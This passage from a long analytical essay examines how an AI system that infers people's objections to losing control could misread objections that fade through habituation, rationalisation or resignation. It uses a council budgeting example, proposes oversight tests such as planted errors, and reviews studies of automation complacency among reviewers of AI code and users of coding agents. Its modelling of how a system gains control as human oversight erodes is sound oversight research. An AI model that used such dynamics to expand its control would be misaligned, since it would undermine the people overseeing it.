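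The system could replace its assumed value of $p$ with the proportion of past objections that succeeded. That would help if councillors' beliefs matched the record, but someone who gave up years ago may not know that objections have since begun to work. A better approach is to change $p$ and see how often councillors object. Suppose the council sets up an appeals panel, and everyone knows that it upholds six objections in ten. If $\lambda$ is still 10, councillors will object 98 per cent of the time. If it has fallen to 3.3, they will object 50 per cent of the time.

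Resignation can also reinforce itself. As the system makes more decisions that nobody can overrule, fewer objections succeed, so $p$ falls further, and so does the estimated penalty.

### Tests that separate the reasons

The appeals panel is one of several tests an overseer could run. The table gives the results to expect if only one reason applies. These are predictions from the definitions, not experimental findings, and real people will often have mixed reasons.

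| Reason | With a real way to take decisions back, people | With planted errors, people | On seeing evidence of failure, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | use it little until something draws their attention | miss many, but find them when told to look | object again if the failure breaks the routine |
| Rationalisation | defend the existing arrangement, at least at first | notice them and make excuses | discount it |
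| Justified trust | use it mainly where the record is poor | find them where they still check | object in proportion to the failure |
| Resignation | use it often | notice them but report few | show little surprise, and object only if it might help |
| Lost skill or memory | use it little, or ask for help | miss them even when told to look | rely on someone else's verdict |

The overseer should first ask people who have never lived with the system, such as members of a similar council that still sets its own budgets, how much they would mind losing control. If they mind less than the first council did ten years ago, the cause must be something other than living with the system, such as news of good results elsewhere.

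Comparing the councillors only with their own past would miss such shifts, which can go in either direction. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two waves of a survey about AI decisions in areas such as medical diagnosis and prisoner release. Support for letting AI decide, with humans able only to intervene, was much lower in the later wave, except in hiring, where it rose from 17.7 to 20.1 per cent. If unexposed people's penalty rises from 10 to 11 while exposed people's falls from 10 to 8, exposure has lowered the penalty by 3, although exposed people's own penalty fell by only 2.

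The comparison fails if the two groups differed from the start. Councils that refused the system may always have been warier of it. Randomly choosing which councils adopt it first would solve this, but once every council has the system, no comparison group will remain.

Next, exposed people need a real way to take decisions back. It should be easy to use, known to work, and available long enough for people to trust it, because otherwise low use would show only distrust. Meng and colleagues found that people abandoned precautions that had no visible effect, so the council should also show members what each intervention changed. A sharp rise in use would suggest that members had been resigned to losing control. Low use is harder to interpret, since members may be content or may no longer know how to write a budget. Offering them a trained budget officer along with the override would help distinguish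 the two.

Planted errors test whether people are still paying attention. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose this for AI agents whose actions need a person's approval. The test occasionally inserts a proposed action with an important error, intercepts it before it can do harm, and records whether the reviewer caught it. They also suggest measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. If the logs show that reviewers approve reflexively, Hsu and colleagues would class the agent as more autonomous than its settings imply. Their paper is a working draft and reports no catch rates.

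On the council, a planted error might be a playground repair that appears twice in the parks budget. Half the members could review the budget as usual, while the other half are told that it contains a mistake. If only the warned members find it, attention has lapsed. If neither group does, members have probably lost the skill to spot it too. The council should also ask members privately what they noticed, because a member who has given up objecting may have seen the error and not reported it. Members should agree in advance to occasional planted errors, and someone other than the budgeting system should choose the errors.

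The council could test whether members' trust depends on how the system performs by giving some of them an audit of a category it handled badly and others an audit of one it handled well. Both audits must be genuine, since false reports of failure would damage the trust that the test is meant to measure. If members object more after the unfavorable audit and less after the favorable one, they are responding to evidence. If neither audit has any effect, their acceptance probably depends on something other than performance.

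The supermarket survey used a similar method. When interviewers told people what the shop would infer from their purchases, acceptance fell from 43 per cent to 33 per cent for an inference about low-fat foods, and to 19 per cent for one about race or ethnicity. Many people had evidently accepted the offer without considering these inferences. But information may not be enough to make resigned people act. Turow and colleagues found that those who knew most about marketing practices were more likely to be resigned, so showing people evidence of failure works best as a test when they can also act on it.

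### Telling change from noise

People also give different answers to the same question from one day to the next, and an overseer can measure this by repeating questions. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, did this for moral judgements by asking members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, the years already spent waiting and the number of dependent children. Participants had up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, about two days apart on average. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled so that people would not recognise them. The analysis covers the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

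On average, participants changed their answers to repeated comparisons 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. They changed their answers less often when nearly every feature favoured the same patient and more often when several features conflicted. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then checked how well the models from different sessions agreed on new comparisons. Agreement tended to be lower when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

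They then divided participants at the median on both measures. Of these, 147 were stable in both their answers and their models, 153 were unstable in both, 49 had stable answers but unstable models, and 55 had unstable answers but stable models. For people who were unstable in both, models trained on an individual's answers were wrong 16 percentage points more often than for people who were stable in both. Their errors also grew with the number of questions since training in three of four tests.

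The people with stable answers came to rely on fewer features over time. They may have been tired and taking a short cut, in which case a system should probably follow their earlier, fuller judgements. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would be a reason to follow the later ones. Their choices fit both explanations, which Keswani and colleagues regard as a fundamental limitation of learning from choices. They recommend asking people for their reasons as well. The council has the same difficulty on a longer timescale, with the added problem that a person who has rationalised a loss will sincerely believe the reasons she gives.

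The study indicates how much people's answers vary when nothing has happened to them. It cannot show how quickly objections fade, because it took most participants little more than a week and none of them lost control of anything. When answers change, the direction of the changes helps to separate noise from a trend. Suppose 29 of 100 councillors change their answer over a year. If 15 of them stop objecting and 14 start, there is little sign of a trend. If 25 stop and 4 start, the objection has probably weakened.

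Noise can also bias the estimate. The councillor with a penalty of 10 objects 73 per cent of the time. If one answer in ten is a slip that reverses what she meant, she will appear to object about 68 per cent of the time, and the system will infer a penalty of 9.3. With two slips in ten, it will infer 8.6. For someone who objects less than half the time, slips make the penalty look higher than it is.

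### Dividing up a fall in the penalty

An overseer can combine these tests to estimate how much of a decline each cause explains. Suppose the inferred penalty has fallen from 10 to 6. Similar people who have never lived with the system now give 9, and exposed people with a working way to take decisions back give 8. Then

$$10 - 6 = \underbrace{(10 - 9)}_{\text{public evidence}} + \underbrace{(9 - 8)}_{\text{exposure itself}} + \underbrace{(8 - 6)}_{\text{resignation}}$$

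One point of the decline comes from evidence available to everyone, because it also appears among people who have never used the system. Two points come from resignation, because that part of the decline disappears when objecting works. The remaining point comes from exposure to the system. It may combine habituation, rationalisation and lost skill with trust that councillors have gained from their own experience. The planted errors and audits can help separate these causes.

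The calculation assumes that the effects are additive, so that each takes off the same amount regardless of the others. In the model of silence, however, the system infers a penalty of $\lambda p / 0.3$, so resignation, which lowers $p$, reduces the penalty by a proportion. To turn 8 into 6, $p$ must have fallen from 0.3 to 0.225, and the same fall would have turned 10 into 7.5. Resignation therefore explains 2 points if the overseer counts it last. If she counts it first, it explains 2.5, which leaves 0.75 each for public evidence and exposure. Resignation is the largest cause in both cases, but the exact figures depend on the assumption that the effects are additive.

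The comparison can also mislead if the groups started at different levels. If the unexposed people began at 11 instead of 10, public evidence explains 2 points and exposure explains none, so the overseer should question both groups before the system arrives. A working way to take decisions back may also undo some rationalisation, because the arrangement no longer seems settled. The 2 points attributed to resignation would then be an overestimate. If councillors doubt that the new procedure works, they are an underestimate.

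A one-point difference in penalty is also hard to detect. In the model of silence with $p = 0.3$, people with a penalty of 9 object 67 per cent of the time, and those with a penalty of 8 object 60 per cent of the time. If each person answers once, a study would need about 750 people in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A single council is far too small for this, so an overseer would have to pool results from many councils.

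Even a rough division can change what the system should do. In the earlier worked example, a system that uses a penalty of 6 takes a third of the decisions, while one that corrects for resignation uses a penalty of 8 and takes a quarter. Whether it should also add back the point lost to exposure depends on whether an objection still deserves weight after people have lost it by getting used to an arrangement.

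## Whether people value a freedom less once it is gone

How far an objection can fade depends partly on how strong it was while people still had control. People may want to make a decision themselves because they expect a better result, or because they want the decision to be theirs. When a system decides well, only the wish to decide for oneself remains as a reason to keep control. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed an experimental method to measure that wish separately and found that the large majority of their subjects valued decision rights beyond any benefit the rights brought them.

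### What people pay to keep control

*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) estimates how much money people give up for control. Participants chose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner answering a quiz question correctly. If they had cared only about money, they would have bet on themselves in 56.4 per cent of decisions, given what they believed about their own and their partner's chances. They did so in 64.9 per cent. The average participant gave up 8 to 15 per cent of the expected earnings from these bets to keep control.

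Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) describe the design more fully in a working paper with the same title. The 108 participants were mostly students. In the three main versions of the experiment, they saw each logic question for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that they, or their partner, would answer it correctly. They then made ten choices between betting on one of their own answers and betting on one of their partner's. Either bet paid $20 if the answer was right. The screen showed their earlier estimates, so they could see when betting on themselves was the worse choice.

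The estimates matter because someone who bets on herself may do so only because she thinks she is better at quizzes. The computer drew the questions at random, so participants with accurate beliefs who cared only about money would have bet on themselves half the time. In the three main versions they did so 59.9 per cent of the time, and overconfidence explained about two-thirds of the excess. A system with data only on the choices could not have separated overconfidence from a dislike of losing control. If it attributed the whole excess to that dislike, it would overstate the dislike nearly threefold. Its estimate would then fall as people learned how good they were, even if they valued control as much as before. Council members who had overrated their own budgeting would produce the same false decline.

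When the two chances were within 10 percentage points of each other, participants bet on themselves 65.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 53.8 per cent that their beliefs justified. When the chances differed by more than 20 points, they almost always took the better bet. For small decisions like these, the wish for control seems to matter mainly when the alternative is about as good. If a budgeting system were clearly better than the councillors, many of them might hand over the parks budget even though their preferences had not changed.

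Participants also differed in how they valued control. By the stricter of two estimation methods, 18 of 69 paid to keep control, 6 paid to avoid it and 45 did neither. A single power penalty for a whole council would average over differences like these.

Some of the premium might reflect discomfort at betting on a stranger. To check, Owens and colleagues told some participants their partner's score on an earlier quiz and the success rate of previous participants on each question. Among them, the average premium per person was no lower. The excess of bets on oneself almost disappeared, but much of that drop came from a few participants who repeatedly bet on their partner at a loss.

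Participants in the experiment gave up control only voluntarily, one bet at a time, and knew that the next choice would be theirs again. The result therefore shows how much people value control while they have it. Other experiments have to show whether that value changes when someone takes the control away.

### Reactance and rationalisation

Psychologists have given two opposite answers. One is the theory of reactance, proposed by Brehm in 1966, which holds that people value a freedom more when they lose it. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) describes an early experiment in which participants were choosing a record as a gift. Those who learned they could not have a particular record rated it as much more desirable. If councillors reacted the same way, they would want the parks budget more after losing it.

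Research on rationalisation predicts that people will want a freedom less once it is gone. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, surveyed 288 people in the week before the American presidential election of 2000. Each person read what looked like an expert forecast, ranging from a 51–43 win for Al Gore to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush, and then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be. Republicans rated each man, including Gore, higher when the forecast favoured him. Democrats did the same for Gore, but the effect on their ratings of Bush was weaker and may have been chance. The ratings of people who supported neither party did not follow the forecasts.

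A forecast also shows people what other voters think, so some may have been copying the majority. The second study avoided this problem by asking 203 Stanford students about a decision that the university's trustees would make. The students read that tuition fees had a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of rising or falling, by a large or a small amount. They minded a large increase less when it was more likely, and liked a large cut less when it was less likely. For small changes, likelihood made no difference.

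Expecting an increase made the students dislike it less, but they still preferred cuts. Similar adjustment could lower the power penalty on the council while leaving it far above zero.

### Certain and uncertain restrictions

Laurin and colleagues proposed that people's response depends on whether a restriction is absolute, meaning complete, certain and permanent. People have a reason to hold on to a freedom and fight for it if the restriction might still fail, but they will feel better if they stop caring when it cannot. This would explain why findings in the two literatures conflict, since most research on rationalisation concerned settled facts, while participants in the record experiment could still buy the record in a shop.

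Their first study tested this idea on 76 undergraduates, who all read that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing else. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. The students then rated how much they supported lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

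Students who thought the law was certain were more favourable to it than those who had not read about any law. Students who thought it depended on a vote were less favourable than that same group, although this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both effects appeared among students who drove often, with standardised coefficients of 0.41 and −0.40, but not among those who rarely drove.

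Someone can come to approve of a speed limit and still enjoy driving fast, so the first study doesn't show that people valued the freedom itself any less. The second study measured this directly. In it, 258 residents of the United States said how important it was to them to use a phone while driving, and how much it would bother them if they couldn't. All of them had read about the dangers. Most had also read about a government plan to ban the practice, which was certain, very likely or somewhat likely to pass. Half the participants read about the United States and half about India.

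The Indian versions test another explanation, that readers may infer from a ban's certainty that it has no serious opponents and must be a good idea. They could infer this about India as easily as about their own country, but the plans for India had no significant effect on how much they valued phone use. Compared with people who read about no ban, those who read that an American ban was certain valued phone use less, and those who read that it might still fail valued it more. The increase was about the same whether the ban was very likely or only somewhat likely.

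That last result is hard to reconcile with the tuition study, in which students minded a large increase less when it was 80 per cent likely than when it was 20 per cent likely. Perhaps a fee increase provokes less reactance because it costs money but forbids nothing. Handing the emergency reserve to a budgeting system would take away a freedom, so the phone study is probably the better guide to that case. If objections weaken gradually as a loss becomes more likely, the decline gives an overseer some warning. If they stay strong until the loss can no longer be avoided, they may fall suddenly.

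Both studies by Laurin and colleagues were small, with about 25 people per group in the first and 32 in the second. The participants read a short text about a mild restriction and answered straight away, before they had lost anything. Laurin and colleagues suggest that people might not rationalise a very sudden or abhorrent restriction, such as a law under which the state arranges all marriages. They add that people's beliefs about a restriction may matter much more than the facts. A councillor who wrongly thinks that the contract with the system is permanent may therefore adjust to it as if it were.

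The theory behind this research is also in some doubt. Work on rationalisation draws partly on cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people change their attitudes to fit what they have already done. In one of its standard experiments, people argue for a view they reject and then move towards it. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) discusses the failure of the largest multi-laboratory attempt to reproduce that result. This failure is a reason to repeat the speed-limit and phone studies on a larger scale before relying on them. It doesn't bear directly on restrictions, though, since nobody in those studies had to justify an action of their own.

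### When a restriction takes effect

Laurin (2018) later studied three real changes, and reports in *Inaugurating Rationalization* that people rationalised each one more in the days just after it took effect than in the days just before.

The first was a ban on selling plastic water bottles in San Francisco. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, Laurin surveyed 29 residents before the ban and 50 others in the week after it began. Those surveyed afterwards saw the ban as less inconvenient and less of a threat to people's rights and freedoms. Because the groups were small and made up of different people, their views might have differed anyway.

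In the second study, 248 smokers in Ontario estimated how much of their smoking they did in various places, including parks and restaurant patios where a new law would soon ban it. About half answered again shortly before the law took effect and gave similar estimates. The others answered again shortly after it took effect and said they had done less of their smoking in the banned places than they had first reported. *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, from the Association for Psychological Science, suggests that they may have adjusted their answers to make the law seem to affect them less.

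People who come to value a lost freedom less may also misremember how much they minded losing it. Ten years after losing control of the parks budget, a councillor might sincerely say that she had never spent much time on it. A system that relied on her statement would lower its estimate of her original objection as well as her present one. Complaints and survey answers from the first year are better evidence of how she felt then, so somebody has to keep them.

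In the third and larger study, Laurin asked the same 621 Americans about Donald Trump's presidency in December 2016, in the week before his inauguration and in the three days after it. Participants were nearly twice as likely to become more positive after the inauguration as more negative. The shift also appeared among people who had wanted someone else to win, people who disapproved of his performance at the inauguration and people who said they had learned nothing new about him. It therefore seems unlikely that they were all responding to evidence that he would be a good president.

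A presidency isn't the loss of a freedom, so this study is weaker evidence about control than its size suggests. It also complicates the idea that a restriction must be permanent before people rationalise it, because everyone knew the term would end after four years. Laurin's explanation is that people rationalise a situation when it feels real, meaning that they recognise it as an immediate part of their lives. *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, lists stability, certainty and the lack of any physical escape among the things that contribute to this feeling. A change also seems to feel more real once it takes effect, even if it has an end date. A council that signed a four-year contract with the system might therefore start to adjust in the first week.

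Laurin concludes that opinion polls about a planned policy will overestimate the opposition that emerges once it begins. If councillors object less within a week of handing budget-setting to a system, the change is more likely to be rationalisation than justified trust, because a week is too short to learn much about how well the system sets budgets. A system that surveyed them before and after the handover could easily misread the change, and might give the later survey more weight because the councillors now had some experience of the arrangement.

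None of the three studies followed people for much more than a week after the change. The effect may grow after that, or it may disappear once the change is no longer new. People also resist some restrictions after they take effect. *How Do I Carry All This Now?* (2021) examines consumers' resistance to Chile's 2019 nationwide ban on plastic bags. Its title suggests one reason such resistance might last, which is that shoppers without a bag face the same problem at every checkout. Similarly, councillors who answer residents' complaints about the roads every week may find losing the roads budget harder to accept than losing a budget they rarely hear about.

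### Adjustment over years

Congestion charges could show whether people's views keep changing over months or years. Before New York's charge began, the Association for Psychological Science predicted from Laurin's studies that motorists would come to see it at least slightly more favourably, whatever it did to their commute. A rise in support would not by itself confirm the prediction, because motorists may be responding to a real improvement in traffic. If support also rises among those whose journeys are no faster, rationalisation becomes a more likely explanation.

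Even then, a congestion charge is only a rough guide to how people respond to losing control. A motorist who dislikes the charge can pay it and drive in as before, but the councillors can't pay a fee to overrule the system. Voters can also elect politicians who promise to abolish the charge.

Political systems provide evidence over a much longer period. Goethe University Frankfurt's *Love for democracy takes time* describes a 2015 study by the economists Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln and Matthias Schündeln, who analysed 380,000 survey responses from 104 countries between 1994 and 2013. They compared people in the same country and year who had lived under democracy for different lengths of time, which rules out explanations that affect a whole country at once, such as a recession. Those who had lived under it longer supported it more. About 8.5 extra years had the same effect on support as having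 a secondary rather than a primary education.

Within a single country and year, how long people have lived under democracy depends largely on their age. The estimate therefore relies on countries having become democratic at different times, which gives people of the same age different amounts of experience with democracy. It also covers only the period in which people have the freedom. It suggests that having control for longer makes people value it more, which is a further reason to expect weaker objections from new councillors who never set a budget.

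Fuchs-Schündeln says that the effect doesn't depend on the type of system and that autocracies also gain support over time. This is closer to the council's situation, because people under an autocracy have little power to overrule those who govern them. Some of the apparent support could be fear, though, since criticising an autocracy can be dangerous. According to the Goethe University Frankfurt statement, radical political changes still occur, and economic hardship or repression can matter more than getting used to a system. People who have grown to accept an arrangement over a long period may therefore still reject it when it starts to hurt them.

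How far people accept a new legal situation also seems to depend on the issue. The Association for Psychological Science notes that support for abortion rights in the United States rose in the year after the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade*, while the decision that legalised same-sex marriage had a smaller effect on attitudes. Both decisions extended freedoms, so they don't show whether acceptance of a lost freedom varies in the same way.

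If the field studies and the democracy study both apply to control, the estimated power penalty could drop within days of a handover and then decline slowly over many years. A system that extrapolated from the first drop would predict that the objection would vanish far too soon. If it started measuring a month after the handover, it would miss the drop and mistake the lower level for the original one.

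### Whether the pattern holds for gradual loss

On this evidence, people seem to object less when a loss looks final and more while they think they can still prevent it. Most of the evidence concerns cases where a single rule was announced with a known starting date. It is less clear what people would do if a system gained control in small steps over several years.

Suppose that in the worked example people think for the first three periods that they can still reverse the system's control, and then consider it final. Suppose also that reactance raises the penalty as quickly as habituation lowers it, much as the two effects were equally strong among the frequent drivers. The penalty then rises from 10 to 13 before it starts to fall by 1 per period. The system takes full control in period 15 instead of period 9, so each period in which the loss looks reversible delays full control by two periods.

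The system's learned restraint would depend on the councillors' belief that they could still undo the arrangement. It would start to weaken when they lost that belief, even if the system had not changed. An overseer might miss this during the first three periods and conclude that the restraint was self-sustaining, because she would see objections growing and the system's control share shrinking from 0.20 to 0.15.

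When people lose a freedom gradually, they may disagree about when the loss has become irreversible. For example, a council might contract out its budget writing one year at a time. The arrangement looks reversible at each renewal, but after ten renewals the officers who used to write the budgets may have retired, and cancelling the contract may no longer be practical. Councillors who still think of it as a one-year contract might go on objecting, while those who have noticed that nobody could take over the work might already have adjusted. Average opposition could then decline slowly even if each councillor changed her mind suddenly.

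Small steps may also provoke less objection because few people care about each one. In the speed-limit study, only frequent drivers responded in either direction, and in the tuition study only large changes had an effect. Suppose that each of ten councillors cares mainly about a different one of ten spending categories, and that each accepts a final loss within a year. If the council loses all ten categories at once, all ten councillors object. If it loses one a year, only one councillor objects at any time, so the system never faces a majority that objects, even though every councillor does at some point.

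The surveys of American internet users are some of the best evidence on gradual loss. People's wish for control over their data barely changed as more of them came to see the loss of that control as settled, whereas the experiments would predict that it would weaken. The weakness of the survey question may explain this. Another possible explanation is that companies took control of personal data gradually, so people never had to come to terms with a new rule all at once. If so, gradual loss may produce resignation more often than rationalisation.

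It also matters whether people's feelings about what they have lost spread to what they still control. The experiments suggest that councillors would come to care less about the six categories they have lost and might care more about the other four if the system seemed likely to take them. Suppose the penalty has fallen to 3 for each lost category and risen to 12 for each one the council still controls. A system that uses one number for all ten would estimate the average, 6.6, and so underestimate by almost half how much councillors would mind losing the emergency reserve. Their objection to losing the reserve has grown, and the restraint weakens only because the system averages that objection with weaker objections to the losses that have already happened.

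A system could avoid this by estimating a separate penalty for each category. But it would have little fresh evidence about the reserve, since councillors have no occasion to complain about losing something they still have, so it would need to ask them. Their answers would depend on how it asked, because a question about a possible takeover might make them feel the reserve was under threat.

The same difficulty affects the test for resignation, which gives members a real way to take decisions back. In the phone study, people who thought a ban might fail valued the freedom more than people who had not heard of any ban. Giving councillors a new chance to reverse a loss might therefore provoke a stronger objection than they had before, rather than only reveal one they had stopped expressing.

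This would change the earlier breakdown of the fall in the penalty from 10 to 6. That breakdown attributed 2 points to resignation because members with a working way to take decisions back gave a penalty of 8. If reactance added 1 to that 8, the underlying penalty is 7. Resignation then explains 1 point of the fall, and exposure to the system explains 2. Asking again after a year or two would help to show whether reactance had raised the figure. By then the councillors should have learned whether they can rely on the new right, and people have less reason to react when they no longer think a freedom is under threat.

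## Whether people object less as automation takes over

In those experiments, people learned of a restriction from an announcement. But automation usually takes over decisions one task at a time while people stay on to supervise, so if they come to object less, the first sign might be that they supervise less closely. People who work with AI agents every day seem to approve more and check less as they gain experience. The wider public, however, has not become less worried about AI.

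### Operators who stop checking

Psychologists use the term automation complacency for people's tendency to monitor a reliable machine less closely and miss its failures. In the best-known experiment, which Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published in 1993, participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. They had to step in when the system missed a fault. They caught far fewer of its misses when its reliability stayed constant than when it went up and down. The problem disappeared when monitoring the gauges was their only task.

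Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later research in 2010. They found complacency among experts as well as beginners, and concluded that practice alone does not cure it. They attributed it mainly to how people divide their attention, since people with several things to do tend to neglect the one that seems to be going well.

An operator who checks a gauge less often may not have changed her mind about who should be in charge, but a system that learns from corrections will still receive fewer of them, especially when it works steadily and people are busy. On the council, the estimated power penalty might therefore fall fastest for the categories that the system runs most smoothly.

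Complacency can also develop over weeks of ordinary use. In a four-week field trial that Ian Reagan and colleagues published in 2021, 20 volunteers drove cars with partial automation. Drivers whose cars could both hold their speed and steer within a lane became more likely over the month to take both hands off the wheel or do something else, such as use a phone. The trial was small, and a month is short compared with ten years on the council. The drivers could also take over the steering whenever they liked, so they kept control throughout.

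### Reviewers of AI-written code

Software development provides more data, because it leaves a record of who approved what. AI coding agents write and edit software with little supervision. When one proposes a change to a shared project, a person usually reviews it first and can approve it, request changes or only comment.

*Habituation at the Gate*, a June preprint by Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such proposals on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth. The data cover 11,429 reviews between January and July 2025.

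| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The number of inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22 per cent. Most of the remaining reviews, both early and late, contained comments but no verdict. Comparing the first half of each person's reviews with the second shows a smaller rise in approval, from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. Between the two halves, 52 per cent of reviewers became more approving, 28 per cent became less so and 20 per cent did not change.

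In the same projects, approval of AI-written code rose from 30.7 per cent in January to 41.7 per cent in July, while approval of human-written code fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June. Reviewers had therefore not become more lenient in general. The comparison uses monthly totals and does not track individuals, although 728 people reviewed both kinds of code. The AI proposals did not get shorter over the period, so having less to read does not explain the rise in approval.

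Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the date by fitting a statistical model to each person's decisions. Approval rose with experience and hardly at all with the date. This result is weaker than it sounds, because each reviewer's experience grows as the months pass, and half the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, which leaves little data for telling the two effects apart.

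They offer three explanations:

- Reviewers may have learned from good results that the agents deserve more trust.
- They may have too much to review, so that they take longer over each proposal but end up approving it.
- They may have got into the habit of approving without looking closely.

The typical time between a proposal and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a backlog. But proposals that waited longer were not reliably more likely to be approved.

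Yu and colleagues lean towards habit as the explanation, because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. Those whose approval rate rose by more than 10 percentage points left about one fewer comment for every two reviews, while those whose approval rate barely changed commented about as much as before. Yu and colleagues argue that if reviewers had come to trust the agents for good reasons, they would have approved more but still inspected the code as thoroughly.

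This argument is open to doubt. Review comments often point out problems, so an equally careful reviewer will write fewer comments if the code has fewer problems. Trust, even when justified, is also a reason to check less.

The study's main gap is that it did not measure code quality. The agents received updates during 2025, and if their code improved enough, reviewers were right to approve more of it. Reviewers who worked with more than one agent became more approving of Copilot, Codex and Devin by similar amounts, 8.7 to 9.8 percentage points. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewers had changed, but the same pattern would appear if all three agents had improved over those months. Testing reviewers with planted errors would be more informative than counting more approvals, because it helps separate trust from habituation.

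In September, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) re-examined the same reviews in *Beyond Lexical Metrics* to see whether the wording of the comments had deteriorated too. They confirmed that approval had risen and found that the rise was gradual. This confirmation is not independent, because both papers use the same data and two of the researchers worked on both.

They found that late comments were about as varied in vocabulary as early ones, referred to the code as specifically and asked for action as often. Average length also stayed about the same, at 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last. So reviewers seem to have written fewer comments without putting less into each one. The two papers' figures are consistent, since 0.79 comments per review at 17.5 words each makes 13.8 words per review, close to the 13.5 in the table.

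This counts slightly against the habit explanation. Someone who had stopped reading closely might write vaguer comments as well as fewer, whereas a careful reader who found fewer faults would write fewer comments of the same quality. But a reviewer might approve most proposals without reading them closely and still read a few properly.

The September paper found that each person's later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than chance would explain, but everyone's changed in a different way. Working on different parts of a project might have been enough to cause that. In the clearest pattern over time, changes in approval rates came before changes in how specifically reviewers referred to the code, so an overseer who monitored that wording for early signs of complacency would probably notice it too late.

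### Developers who stop approving each step

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time of the study, the agent by default asked for permission before each action, such as running a command, but users could approve everything in advance. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

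Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, stopping it in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with about 5 per cent for new users. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent. A system that learned only from advance approvals would infer that people object less to its independence as they gain experience, while one that learned only from interruptions would infer that they object nearly twice as often.

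Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise. A user who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, because the agent keeps stopping and she can refuse. Once she approves everything in advance, she steps in by interrupting. Similarly, a councillor might stop signing each payment and instead read a monthly summary, then telephone the office when something looks wrong. She would check less often but still have control. The agent's control share doesn't rise either, as long as the user can stop it and reverse what it has done.

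The rise in interruptions is only partial evidence that experienced users are watching closely, because people interrupt for many reasons. In Anthropic's sample, 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data less favourably, saying that experienced users grant agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

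The most experienced users are also unusually heavy users. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published in February must have averaged about five a day. Part of the difference between new and experienced users may therefore be a difference between casual and enthusiastic users rather than a change in anyone's behaviour.

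Anthropic was studying its own product and has a commercial interest in finding that people can supervise agents safely without approving each step. It uses the results to argue against rules requiring such approval. The company also says its researchers could not inspect the underlying data by hand because of privacy constraints, so they relied on Claude to classify much of it, including the reasons for interruptions.

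Some of the data suggest that the trust is justified. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to test. A council can't quickly test whether a budget works, so councillors would have less opportunity to learn when they could safely stop checking.

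Later data from the company suggest that habit plays a part too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of plans. It also reports that paid testers caught about 17 per cent of planted dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to support a change that removes most of the prompts. The figures are still hard to explain by justified trust alone, because the testers became less likely to catch plainly dangerous commands.

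### What the public says

Developers choose to use these tools, but most members of the public have had less say in how AI spreads. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 37 per cent were more concerned in 2021, 38 per cent in 2022 and 52 per cent in 2023. The proportion has barely changed since, at 51, 50 and, in June 2026, 52 per cent. The proportion who were more excited fell from 18 to 9 per cent over the whole period.

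The stable total since 2023 conceals opposite changes among people of different ages. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 42 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 59 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 61 | 56 | 59 |

Concern among people aged 50 to 64 has fallen by 12 points since 2023. This is consistent with habituation, but the survey doesn't show why concern fell. Over the same three years, concern among the youngest adults rose by 13 points, even though most of them use chatbots and have had plenty of opportunity to get used to AI. Tracking only the national figure would have missed both changes.

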